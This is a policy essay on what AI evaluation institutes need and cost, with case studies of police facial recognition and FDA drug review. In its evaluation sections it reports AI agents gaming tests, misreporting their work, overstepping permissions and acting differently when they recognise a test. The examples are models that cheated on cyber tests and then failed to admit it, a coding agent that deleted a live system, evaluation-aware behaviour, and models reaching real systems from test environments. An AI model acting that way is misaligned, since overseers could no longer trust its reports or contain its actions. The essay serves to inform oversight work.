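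The results reached police chiefs in September 2024. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to reconstruct what happened next. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for how similar two faces must be before the system reports a possible match. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches were correct, and the forces complained about losing them. Within weeks the council lowered the threshold again.

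Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only at the end of November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The police chiefs had known for more than a year. The Home Office published the results that December. Its summary gave the system's success rate as over 99% when the right person was in the database, but described the bias only as affecting some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The laboratory found false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, as Quinn reported on the news site Digit.

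In 2026 the inspectorate reported that police forces could not clearly show that retrospective facial recognition searches had improved their performance, though they run more than 300,000 a year. It also could not establish whether the bias had led to any wrongful arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Forces often hadn't kept the records needed to answer either question. This is the best evidence for measuring early. If the police had recorded outcomes from 2013, they would know how many fewer crimes they solve with a higher threshold and how many more people they wrongly suspect with a lower one.

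The case also partly supports the objection that findings change nothing without legal power. The laboratory could not order anyone to keep the safer setting, and the police dropped it as soon as it became inconvenient. But the Home Office did buy a replacement algorithm and ask for the inspection. Courts can get much faster results. In 2022 a court in Buenos Aires ordered a technical examination of the city's face recognition system for fugitives. The examination showed that officials had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the case ended with the system declared unconstitutional, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount. Even there the judges needed someone able to examine the system, so legal power makes measurement more useful but can't replace it.

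### Frontier dangers or systems already in use

Perhaps the most serious objection to the new institutes is that they measure the wrong things. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that governments designed the institutes to study what frontier models might do, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks or escaping human control. Meanwhile, ordinary algorithms already decide who gets welfare, medical attention or a visit from social services, and in many countries nobody checks them.

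Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion, of which less than 0.5%, or at most about $21 million, goes to oversight.

The few audits that exist also found fixable problems. Robot Laura, a Brazilian system, warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were correct for 67.9% of the men it flagged but only 39.3% of the women. It also missed deterioration disproportionately often in young women. The auditors recommended recalibrating the system and warning staff in the meantime. Eticas sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of the international association of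 algorithmic auditors, so both would benefit if more institutions had to commission audits. However, anyone who knows of more published audits can correct the count.

The institutes have a reasonable defence for focusing on frontier models. There are only a few of these models, each reaches a very large number of people, and some tests need secret knowledge that only states have. Local systems are numerous and each needs its own data, so a regulator, a university or a court may be better placed to examine them. This defence works fairly well in rich countries, which have other layers of scrutiny beneath the institutes, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept. Most of the countries they studied have no such layers.

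It is also an exaggeration to say that the institutes ignore systems in use. CAISI has an agreement to support the evaluation of AI that the US government buys, according to NIST. Its monitoring report drew on three workshops, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds:

| Kind of monitoring | What it checks |
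|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still does what it should |
| Operations | Whether the service stays up and consistent |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other |
| Security | Whether attackers can break or misuse it |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and standards |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether its wider effects are good for people |

But the report only lists what monitoring would involve and why it is hard, and CAISI has not reported doing it across the economy. The obstacles include a lack of trusted methods, competitive pressure, privacy and a shortage of qualified staff. The staff shortage has affected CAISI too, as four of the report's eight authors had left NIST by the time it came out. In Britain, AISI has said it will not focus on bias, which is a large part of what auditors of public services look for.

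General-purpose models are making the two sides of this dispute harder to separate. Police forces once had to commission a separate tool for each task, and building one meant defining a right answer and counting errors. Now an officer can ask a chatbot to summarise a witness statement. Relins and Birks argue that nobody knows how to measure whether such a summary is good enough, since it can leave out the detail that matters even when every sentence in it is true. Testing whether the same model can build a weapon doesn't show whether its summaries are good enough. An officer can check a summary properly only by reading the whole statement, in which case the summary saves no time.

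Relins and Birks want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until there is evidence for each kind of use. An independent body would produce and publish that evidence, and would have the power to refuse or withdraw permission. But they also say the evidence has to come from operational conditions, and a pause would prevent anyone from collecting it there. Trials on closed cases, where investigators already know what mattered, could provide some of the evidence, but they would not show how tired officers use the tool at the end of a shift.

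Frontier AI systems may also need monitoring for dangers after their release. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, asked to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. They propose collecting conversations that users post online and watching for unexpected network connections, to catch AI systems that deceive people or exceed their permissions. They have not been able to validate these methods because there is no confirmed case of the loss of control they are looking for. But a team that collected these conversations could also pass on evidence of bias or bad advice.

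The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that British regulators in health, finance and other sectors monitor the systems in their own fields, while a central body deals with the developers of general-purpose models, so that each company does not face a dozen overlapping demands. Countries without such regulators need another route. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want the development banks and donors that pay for much of the AI in poorer countries to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. The condition would also have to cover publication, since a funder prompted the child-welfare audit.

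## What an AI assessment takes and what an assessment body costs

Most of the money in an AI assessment goes on skilled people, who do much of their work before they have the model. Suppose a developer plans to release a frontier model in six weeks, and a government institute wants to know whether the model could break into a company's computer network without human help. The case is invented, but a real institute would need roughly the following:

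| Step | Staff | Computing power and facilities | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree access | Lawyers, a security officer, a lead tester | Secure storage for the developer's documents | The developer's consent, or a law that compels access |
| Choose the threat | Cyber specialists, policy staff | A secure room for secret intelligence | Security clearances |
| Build tasks | Software engineers, cyber specialists | Servers that imitate a company's network | Legal cover for writing attack tools |
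| Elicit full ability | Engineers who know AI models well | Computing for thousands of trial runs | Use of a version with its safeguards switched off |
| Run the test | Engineers, and someone on watch | An isolated network | The right to keep full logs |
| Compare with people | Paid professionals | The same network | The professionals' consent |
| Estimate uncertainty | A statistician | An ordinary computer | None |
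| Report | Authors, an outside reviewer, lawyers | Secure storage for the full version | The right to publish without the developer's approval |

### Agreeing access

An institute without legal powers must negotiate access to an unreleased model before testing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm their own results, add an independent method or fill gaps in expertise.

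*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with testers who work inside a company, recommends agreeing on access rights, how secrets are handled, the testers' independence and their legal protection before the review begins. Otherwise a developer can narrow access just as the testers find something worrying. Developers reasonably worry that one careless tester could leak a valuable model, so they may insist on company-managed laptops, vetting, limited sessions and a log of everything the testers do. But if these precautions also let the developer control the testers' notes, readers have less reason to trust the result.

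The two sides also have to agree how deep the access goes. With black-box access, testers send the model prompts and see its answers and actions. That is enough to show that a model can break into a network, but it is a poor way to find out why a model failed or whether it deliberately underperformed. For that, testers may want the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, so *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues for deeper access with layered defences against hackers and insiders.

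### What the AEF-1 standard requires

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside tests of AI systems. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations, published it in December 2025 as a standard with a checklist, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce is a non-profit that founded the forum and chairs it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise the conditions:

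- Access: testers can at least put open-ended queries to the system, and ideally can examine its internals.
- Computing power: testers have enough to explore and to repeat tests after changing them.
- Time: testers have long enough for a thorough assessment.
- Autonomy: testers decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results.

The developer must also have no organisational or financial control over the testers, who have to disclose conflicts of interest.

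The institute in the example could fail for lack of time alone. Six weeks may be enough to test a model with existing tasks, but it is far too short to develop new ones. The institute could also fail if it relied on free computing credits from the developer and they ran out before the testers had finished exploring the model.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out gaps in the rules on conflicts of interest. The checklist question covers only testers who simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last month, or is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer no. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this, but the answer on the checklist was still "No". By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from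 the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman also notes that a developer's competitor could control the testers without breaking the rule on control, although the testers would have to disclose any shares the competitor held in them. He argues that no checklist can stop testers from worrying that they will lose access to the next model if they write a harsh report.

A government institute easily passes the test of financial control, because taxpayers fund it. Its staff may still hope to work for a developer one day, and if it tests by agreement with developers, it too could lose access. The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more from testers who work inside companies. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says they should keep full editorial control and their organisation should have no other significant business with frontier developers. The forum also wants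 each developer to admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree.

### From a threat to a set of tasks

The question "Can it hack?" is too vague to test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says evaluators should define exactly what they want to measure and justify why their tasks measure it. The institute in the example might test whether the model, starting with one employee's password, can take control of a network of 20 machines that run common business software.

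An assessment team needs someone who knows how real attackers work. Without specialists, engineers tend to test whatever a computer can easily mark, a risk the guidance also mentions. In some fields, such as nuclear weapons, the specialists work for other parts of government.

Testers can save money by using public tests. AISI's free software, Inspect, includes many of them, as does Singapore's equivalent, Moonshot. But models may already score near the maximum on a public test, or its questions may have been in their training data. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces the second problem, so an institute that wants a reliable test often has to build its own and keep it secret.

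The international guidance is less useful here because it covers automatically marked tests that someone else has already built. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, studies of whether a model helps human users, and the extra difficulties of testing AI agents. The network test in the example is therefore largely outside its scope, though much of the guidance on running tests still applies.

### Elicitation and the test runs

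Suppose the institute has built 100 tasks. The guidance suggests using two to five for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score, so the team might divide its tasks into 4, 72 and 24. It tries different prompts, tools and settings on the 72, and does not look at the 24 until it has finished tuning. If the team tuned its prompts on the same tasks it used for the final score, the score would partly measure how well the prompts fitted those tasks.

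Elicitation can use more computing power than the final test. If the team tries ten set-ups on each of the 72 tasks and repeats each attempt three times, it makes 2,160 runs. Ten attempts at each of the 24 final tasks add 240. An institute that budgets only for the final test would have to cut back on elicitation, and might report that the model is less dangerous than it is.

The team should start with a few small runs to catch mistakes cheaply, and keep complete logs that include the model version and every setting. The same model can perform worse with one computing provider than with another, because providers compress models or configure them differently. If the team's early scores are far below the developer's, it should look for a fault like this before it concludes anything about the model.

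Someone also has to read the logs, because models cheat and a team that didn't check could mistake an answer found online for a successful attack. AISI put five leading models through 475 runs each and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or probing the evaluation software, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked, the models both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. The stronger models did not cheat more often than the weaker ones. AISI checks its logs partly by hand and partly with a language model, which can miss cases, so it treats its counts as minimums.

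### Human comparison, uncertainty and reporting

A minister can't tell much from a score of 50% without knowing whether a student could do the tasks or only an experienced professional could. If two professionals each spend ten hours on each of the 100 tasks, comparing the model with people takes 2,000 hours of their time, or about one person's working year. The institute can collect the human results before the model arrives and reuse them for later models, which is one of the strongest practical arguments for standing capacity.

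The final score also has a margin of error. The standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so if the model succeeds on 12 of the 24 final tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/24), or about 10 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 30% to 70%. Repeating the same 24 tasks would show how consistent the model is, but it would not make them more representative of the networks an attacker might face. To halve the margin, the team needs four times as many final tasks, or 96. It could keep the same 72 for tuning, because the number of tuning tasks matters more than their share of the total.

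The formula also leaves out some of the uncertainty. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary for more reasons when testers assess a whole system instead of a model, and for still more when they assess several agents working together. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, on how hard it is to apply results outside the test setting.

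A good report gives the settings, the failures and the margin of error along with the score. The institute can make selective reporting harder by preregistering the test, which means agreeing on the method and a draft of the report before it gets access to the model. The developer can keep an embarrassing result from the public if the institute has no right to publish. If the institute reports after the six weeks are up, the developer can still repair the model, but people will already be using it.

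### Two limits that money alone does not remove

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. The UK's AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rather than how capable it is.

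A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the thought. Anthropic tried to measure how often models do act on it by examining their internal activity as well as their words. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts these figures and mainly objects that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

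Testers could run each scenario twice, once with signs that it is a test and once without, and compare the model's behaviour. But they can't be sure they have removed every sign, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. More money would pay for more realistic scenarios and for research into what happens inside models, but nobody yet knows how to measure unspoken recognition reliably.

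Tests of ability are less affected when a model recognises that it is being tested, because a model that breaks into the network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. But a model that recognises the test may also fail on purpose.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that a model often decided, for invalid reasons, that real people were part of a simulation. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model thought nothing was real.

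The second limit is isolation. In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, models reached real systems because the test environment was not properly cut off from the internet. After its own incident, AISI began adding real-time monitoring and finer controls on network connections, and searched about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An institute can buy a secure facility, but its staff still have to configure every test correctly. Sealing a network completely also makes it less realistic, and a model may then recognise the test more easily.

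### What continuous monitoring needs

The workload of repeated testing depends partly on how often developers release new models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 systems over two years, or about 15 a year.

Each round of testing can also take longer than the last. The time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Safeguards had improved, which made testing them more work. When a test stops being useful, the institute has to run the old and new versions on the same models for a while to tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or the test.

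Developers hold the best data on what people do with AI, which test scores don't show. They can see how many customers use a model, for what, and how often a safeguard stops them. An institute could ask for regular totals rather than private conversations, for example the monthly number of accounts banned for attempted hacking. To get these totals, it would need a legal power or an agreement, and it would need an analyst who could notice when a company changes how it counts. Yearly surveys of organisations that use AI fill some of the gaps, but they need statisticians and steady funding.

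Incident reports cover failures that tests and surveys would miss. METR documented 44 cases in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, and it wants companies to log such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For the worst cases, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the model involved and analyse its training data. This would take much of the same access, computing power and expertise as a pre-release evaluation. The institute also needs usage data to interpret the number of reports. If reports double in a year while the use of AI agents triples, agents may have become safer.

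### The Institute for Progress estimate

An assessment body's basic budget is its number of staff times the full cost of each, plus the cost of computing power, secure facilities and outside research. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, used this approach to estimate what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It estimated $26 million a year for a "limited" CAISI and $84 million for an "equipped" one, when CAISI had about $15 million.

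IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8, based on the ratio of NIST's internal operating costs to its salaries, and gets about $350,000 per person. The headcounts below are each team's budget divided by that figure, and the last four lines are IFP's percentages applied to its total.

| Line of the equipped budget | Cost per year | Staff |
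|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership, operations and other support staff | $12.7 million | 36 |
| Other overhead, 10% of staff costs | $6.5 million | |
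| Contracts and grants, 10% of staff costs and overhead | $7.1 million | |
| Computing power, 8% of staff costs and overhead | $5.7 million | |
| Total | $84 million | 184 |

The first line pays for leading researchers and for links with other research programmes. The second is the largest because CAISI would have to build tests for weapons, cyber attacks and backdoors in foreign models. The third covers running those tests, reading the logs, and working with intelligence agencies on how other countries use AI. It also pays for helping to set up a centre where banks and utilities would report AI-enabled attacks so that others could protect themselves. The fourth pays for turning findings into shared standards and representing the US abroad.

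The budget line for support staff looks high. IFP says it assumed one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, but the total would fund about one for every four people in the main teams. With one for every six, the budget would be about $79 million. The overhead line may also count some costs twice, because the 1.8 multiplier already includes NIST's operating costs.

Other budget lines look low. IFP expects tests to run for many years before they need major updates, which would free engineers for other work. METR's experience suggests otherwise, because within weeks it called its January 2026 task set nearly saturated. If tests keep becoming saturated this quickly, CAISI will need most of those 70 people every year.

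The budget includes only $5.7 million for computing power. If the 109 people who would build and run tests used AI at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher, about $600,000 per person a year at list prices, they could spend more than ten times the computing budget.

By the same arithmetic, the limited version would pay for about 57 people. They would run basic tests of foreign and American models and write baseline standards, but would have little time to work with industry, intelligence agencies or other countries. IFP also calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on its institute as a share of the government budget. That comparison is a poor measure of need, because testing a model costs about as much in a large country as in a small one.

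### The CAISI+ proposal

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 Federation of American Scientists memo by a fellow of its policy programme, proposes a much larger centre called CAISI+. The centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. It would test frontier models, do its own safety research and warn the president directly about AI emergencies.

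The annual cost includes employing 80 to 150 technical staff. Of the whole workforce, 40% to 60% would do technical research and 25% to 35% would work on security, including attempts to misuse models. Another 10% to 15% would work on policy and strategy, and 15% to 20% would work in support.

If policy and support staff make up 30% of the total, the centre would employ about 114 to 214 people. At IFP's cost per head, they would cost $40 million to $75 million a year. That would leave $27 million to $80 million for computing power, security and outside research, compared with the roughly $13 million that IFP budgets for computing, contracts and grants.

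The set-up cost is high because CAISI+ would host the weights of frontier models on its own computers and run some tests with secret data, for example on the design of nuclear weapons. The memo suggests a cluster of 128 to 512 advanced AI chips, far fewer than the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its models in 2024. Even at an assumed $100,000 per chip, including the server, 512 chips would cost about $51 million, less than a fifth of the upper set-up figure.

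Much of the rest would presumably go on the building and its security. The core facility would have no connection to outside networks and would meet Security Level 5, the research organisation RAND's standard for protecting model weights from hostile states. The memo cites a warning from the consulting firm Gladstone AI that no existing data centre or AI laboratory is secure enough, so part of the money would go on working out how to build one. Without the facility, the centre could not safely host model weights, which would severely limit its tests.

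Less sensitive tests would run on computers at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The laboratories' classified computers could also be used until the government has built the secure facility, according to the summary in IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The summary also recommends exempting the centre from freedom of information requests for companies' sensitive commercial information, because developers might otherwise refuse to share it.

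Construction would begin 12 to 18 months into the programme, with full capacity some time after 18 months. If the money took another 18 months to arrive, as it can for a NIST budget request, full operation would come at least three years after the request. The memo proposes moving existing funds at the start to shorten this delay.

### Why the estimates differ, and what happens when the assumptions change

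IFP's estimate of $84 million a year falls within the CAISI+ range. IFP started from tasks the government had already given CAISI and costed mainly the people to do them. The CAISI+ memo started from the most extreme risks and also included an emergency service, a research programme and a building. Over five years at full size, IFP's version would cost $420 million and CAISI+ between $490 million and $1.05 billion, including set-up. Which estimate fits depends largely on whether the government wants to hold the models itself or test them on someone else's computers.

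IFP's budget is easy to rework because most of it follows from one salary:

| Change to the $84 million budget | New total per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI tests twice as many models | About $105 million |
| Pay doubles and all other costs stay the same | About $120 million |
| Staff who build and run tests use AI at the OpenAI median rate | About $144 million |
| Pay doubles and every other line rises in proportion | $168 million |

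To test twice as many models, CAISI would need up to twice as many people to monitor AI and run evaluations, at $13.7 million plus 10% overhead. It would also need another $5.7 million of computing power. It could reuse its tests, so the budget would rise by only a quarter. If the new models were so much better that they needed new tests, the $24.6 million budget for development would also grow.

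Doubling pay costs more because it affects all 184 people. Doubling only the salaries adds about $36 million, which gives the lower figure of $120 million. The higher figure follows IFP's method, which calculates every budget line as a multiple of salary, but rent and electricity don't double when people get a raise. The true cost would probably be nearer the lower figure, plus some increase in pensions and other benefits.

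Higher pay might not fill the posts either. METR has raised money but has been struggling to hire enough researchers, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in an interview cited in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If CAISI paid more, some of its new staff would probably come from METR and similar organisations, so the total number of people able to test frontier models would rise by less than CAISI's headcount.

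## Medicines: how regulators built their own science

People who want governments to approve AI models before release often cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an example. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA used the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff to review prescription drugs alone, at a cost of $1.76 billion, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The largest centre yet proposed for testing AI in the US would employ roughly 200 people. The FDA took most of a century to reach its size, and it lost about a fifth of its staff in little more than a year.

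### From seizing drugs to approving them

Under a 1906 law, American companies could sell new medicines without testing them. In 1937 one company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide. By the FDA's count, it killed 107 people, many of them children. Nearly all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the product, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. They could legally seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

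A reform bill had been before Congress since 1933. By 1937 its supporters and opponents had settled most of their differences but the bill had stalled, and the deaths hastened its passage in 1938 (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how the FDA changed from a policing agency that mostly confiscated bad drugs into one that evaluated new ones.

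The evaluation was light at first. A company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and the agency approved most drugs within a few months, according to the Harvard News Office. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused thousands of birth defects in the late 1950s and early 1960s, mostly outside the United States. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up the American application because she thought the safety evidence was too weak. In 1962 Congress barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it, and required them to show through well-controlled studies that the drug worked.

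The FDA got these duties before it had the capacity to carry them out. It had to re-examine more than 3,000 products it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on safety alone, and it hired the National Academy of Sciences to assemble panels of outside experts for the job. It did not define a well-controlled study until 1970.

### How a review works

The drug company plans, runs and pays for the trials. The FDA can stop a trial before it starts, but it does not test the drug itself. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians, explains that the agency instead reviews the full study reports. The company also hands over data on individual patients so that FDA statisticians can redo the analysis.

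Suppose a company gives a drug to 200 people and a placebo to another 200. It reports that 60% improved on the drug and 45% on the placebo, but it counted only those who finished the trial. In the drug group, 60 people dropped out and 84 of the remaining 140 improved. In the placebo group, 10 dropped out and 86 of the remaining 190 improved. If a reviewer counts everyone who dropped out as a failure, the rates become 42% and 43%, and the drug's advantage disappears. A reviewer who saw only the company's percentages could not discover this.

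Physicians, statisticians, toxicologists and chemists work on each application together, and inspectors visit factories and trial sites. Of the 5,153 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025, 3,487 were at the FDA's drug centre and 1,095 were at its centre for biologics, which covers products such as vaccines and gene therapies.

Reviewers also depend on regulatory science, which is research into the tests and standards a regulator uses to judge products. The FDA has had its own laboratory for this since the early 1970s. The laboratory, the National Center for Toxicological Research in Arkansas, studies how chemicals harm the body and how to detect the harm earlier. In 2011 the agency began funding centres of regulatory science at universities, starting with Maryland and Georgetown. These centres do research the agency needs and train people who may later work for it. Drug companies' fees can pay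 for research only if it relates to drug review, so the more general work depends on taxpayers.

### Watching drugs after approval

Even a good trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect hits one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. The FDA therefore collects reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies. These reports are made only when someone suspects the drug, and they don't show how many people took it without trouble.

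In 2007, Congress told the FDA to build a better system, and the result was Sentinel, which uses insurance claims and medical records. The records stay with the insurers and health systems that hold them. To find out whether a new diabetes drug causes heart attacks, for example, the FDA sends each of these organizations the same program. Each one runs it on its own records and returns summary figures, which the FDA combines.

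Drug fees contributed $10 million to Sentinel in fiscal 2025, less than 1% of the fee money the FDA spent on drug review. About $4.5 million went to developing the system, $2.4 million to analysing safety problems and $1.2 million to getting and maintaining the data.

The FDA can also approve a drug on condition that the company does further studies. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals*, which covers new drugs approved in 2020, raises doubts about whether the agency can make companies finish these studies on time. Any system that approves products early and relies on later studies has this weakness.

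### Fees in exchange for deadlines

By 1991 the average review took 33 months, and applications were piling up because the FDA had too few reviewers. Drug companies were willing to pay fees to fund more. According to the industry association BIO (2026), their conditions were that the fees be reasonable, that all the money go to improving reviews, and that the FDA commit to performance targets. Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act on these terms in 1992.

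The FDA had to decide on 90% of applications within 12 months, or within six months for priority drugs. In 1997 the 12-month deadline was shortened to 10 months. By 2001 the average time had fallen to 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average can exceed the deadline because the deadline applies to a single round of review, and a company whose application fails the first round may fix it and try again.

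Drug company fees paid for about half of new-drug review in 2008 and 77% in fiscal 2025. A company that applied in fiscal 2026 with new clinical data owed $4,682,003, plus $442,213 a year for each approved product, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA's Annual Prescription Drug Fees Rise to Fund Reviews and Staffing*. Small firms and makers of drugs for rare diseases are often exempt. In 2025 these and a few other exemptions covered 43% of applications, counting each application without clinical data as half.

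The fee design addresses two worries. The first is that income will swing with the number of applications. The FDA aims to get 80% of the money from the annual charges, so when application fees came in 25% below the estimate in 2024, total fee income was only 0.12% below its estimate. The second is that the FDA will approve drugs to earn more. It sets the total first and divides it among the companies, so approving another drug mostly lowers the other companies' annual charges.

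Congress also tried to stop fees from replacing public money. The FDA may use the fees only if it spends at least as much taxpayer money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. In 2025 that minimum was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million. But the minimum rises only with inflation, while drug review has grown much faster, so the fees' share can keep rising without the FDA breaking the rule.

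Every five years the FDA negotiates new targets with the industry, and Congress has to renew the fees. The current law expires in September 2027. If Congress failed to renew it, drug review would lose most of its funding.

### The dispute over deadlines

Critics had long suspected that the deadlines pushed reviewers into approving drugs too soon. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. Among drugs approved after the deadlines took effect, they compared those that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others. Approval was 3.4 times as likely in those two months as at any other time, CTV News reported. Of the drugs approved just before the deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, compared with 3% of the rest.

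The FDA published its own statistics within days, which also showed more withdrawals among the drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug reviews, said the agency could always say no and would not approve a drug before it was ready to do so. The FDA also found mistakes in Carpenter's data. In July he admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, said the FDA had missed some too, and put the raw data online. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs against 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

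Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few missing warnings would matter a lot. Even so, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A more serious problem is that the drugs may have differed to begin with. Reviewers probably take longer over drugs with worrying data, and those drugs may be more dangerous regardless of when they are approved. However, drugs approved after the deadline had presumably been difficult too, and they caused fewer problems later.

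In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first examined the timing of approvals for 1,034 drugs, going back to 1950. Once the six-month deadline existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. Approvals had not bunched this way before. They then examined 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, allowing for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They suspect that reviewers run out of time to work on label warnings and plans for managing a drug's risks.

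The FDA's side disputed this too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found clear errors in the new data and important factors missing from the analysis. When they corrected both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also answered the 2008 study.

The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approves drugs, but whether they made the drugs less safe remains disputed. Carpenter and colleagues accept that even if the deadlines did reduce safety, they may have done more good than harm, since patients also suffer when a useful drug arrives late. Outsiders could debate the question because approval dates, warnings and withdrawals are public.

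### The cuts of 2025

The FDA's staff doubled between 2008 and 2024, from 9,818 full-time equivalents to 19,744, according to *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Fees rose from 23% to 48% of the FDA's funding. In 2024 it received about $3.3 billion from fees and $3.6 billion from taxpayers.

The Trump administration then cut the agency's staff through layoffs, buyouts and early retirement. By April 2026 it had 4,550 fewer staff, a fall of almost 22%, according to a letter from Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the agency. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*, reports that in fiscal 2025 the drug centre lost a net 1,093 people and the biologics centre a net 224.

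Industry money did not prevent the layoffs. Then-commissioner Marty Makary said no scientists, reviewers or inspectors had lost their jobs. But the agency had dismissed people who booked inspectors' travel and most of the team that negotiates the fees, and it had to rehire some of them. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity* reports that the division handling drug-safety questions from doctors and the public lost 75% to 90% of its staff.

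Some of the drug companies' fees paid for severance. The official count of drug review staff rose from 5,001 to 5,153 during the cuts, but the FDA told the industry that the count included employees on administrative leave. The higher figure therefore overstates how many people were reviewing drugs.

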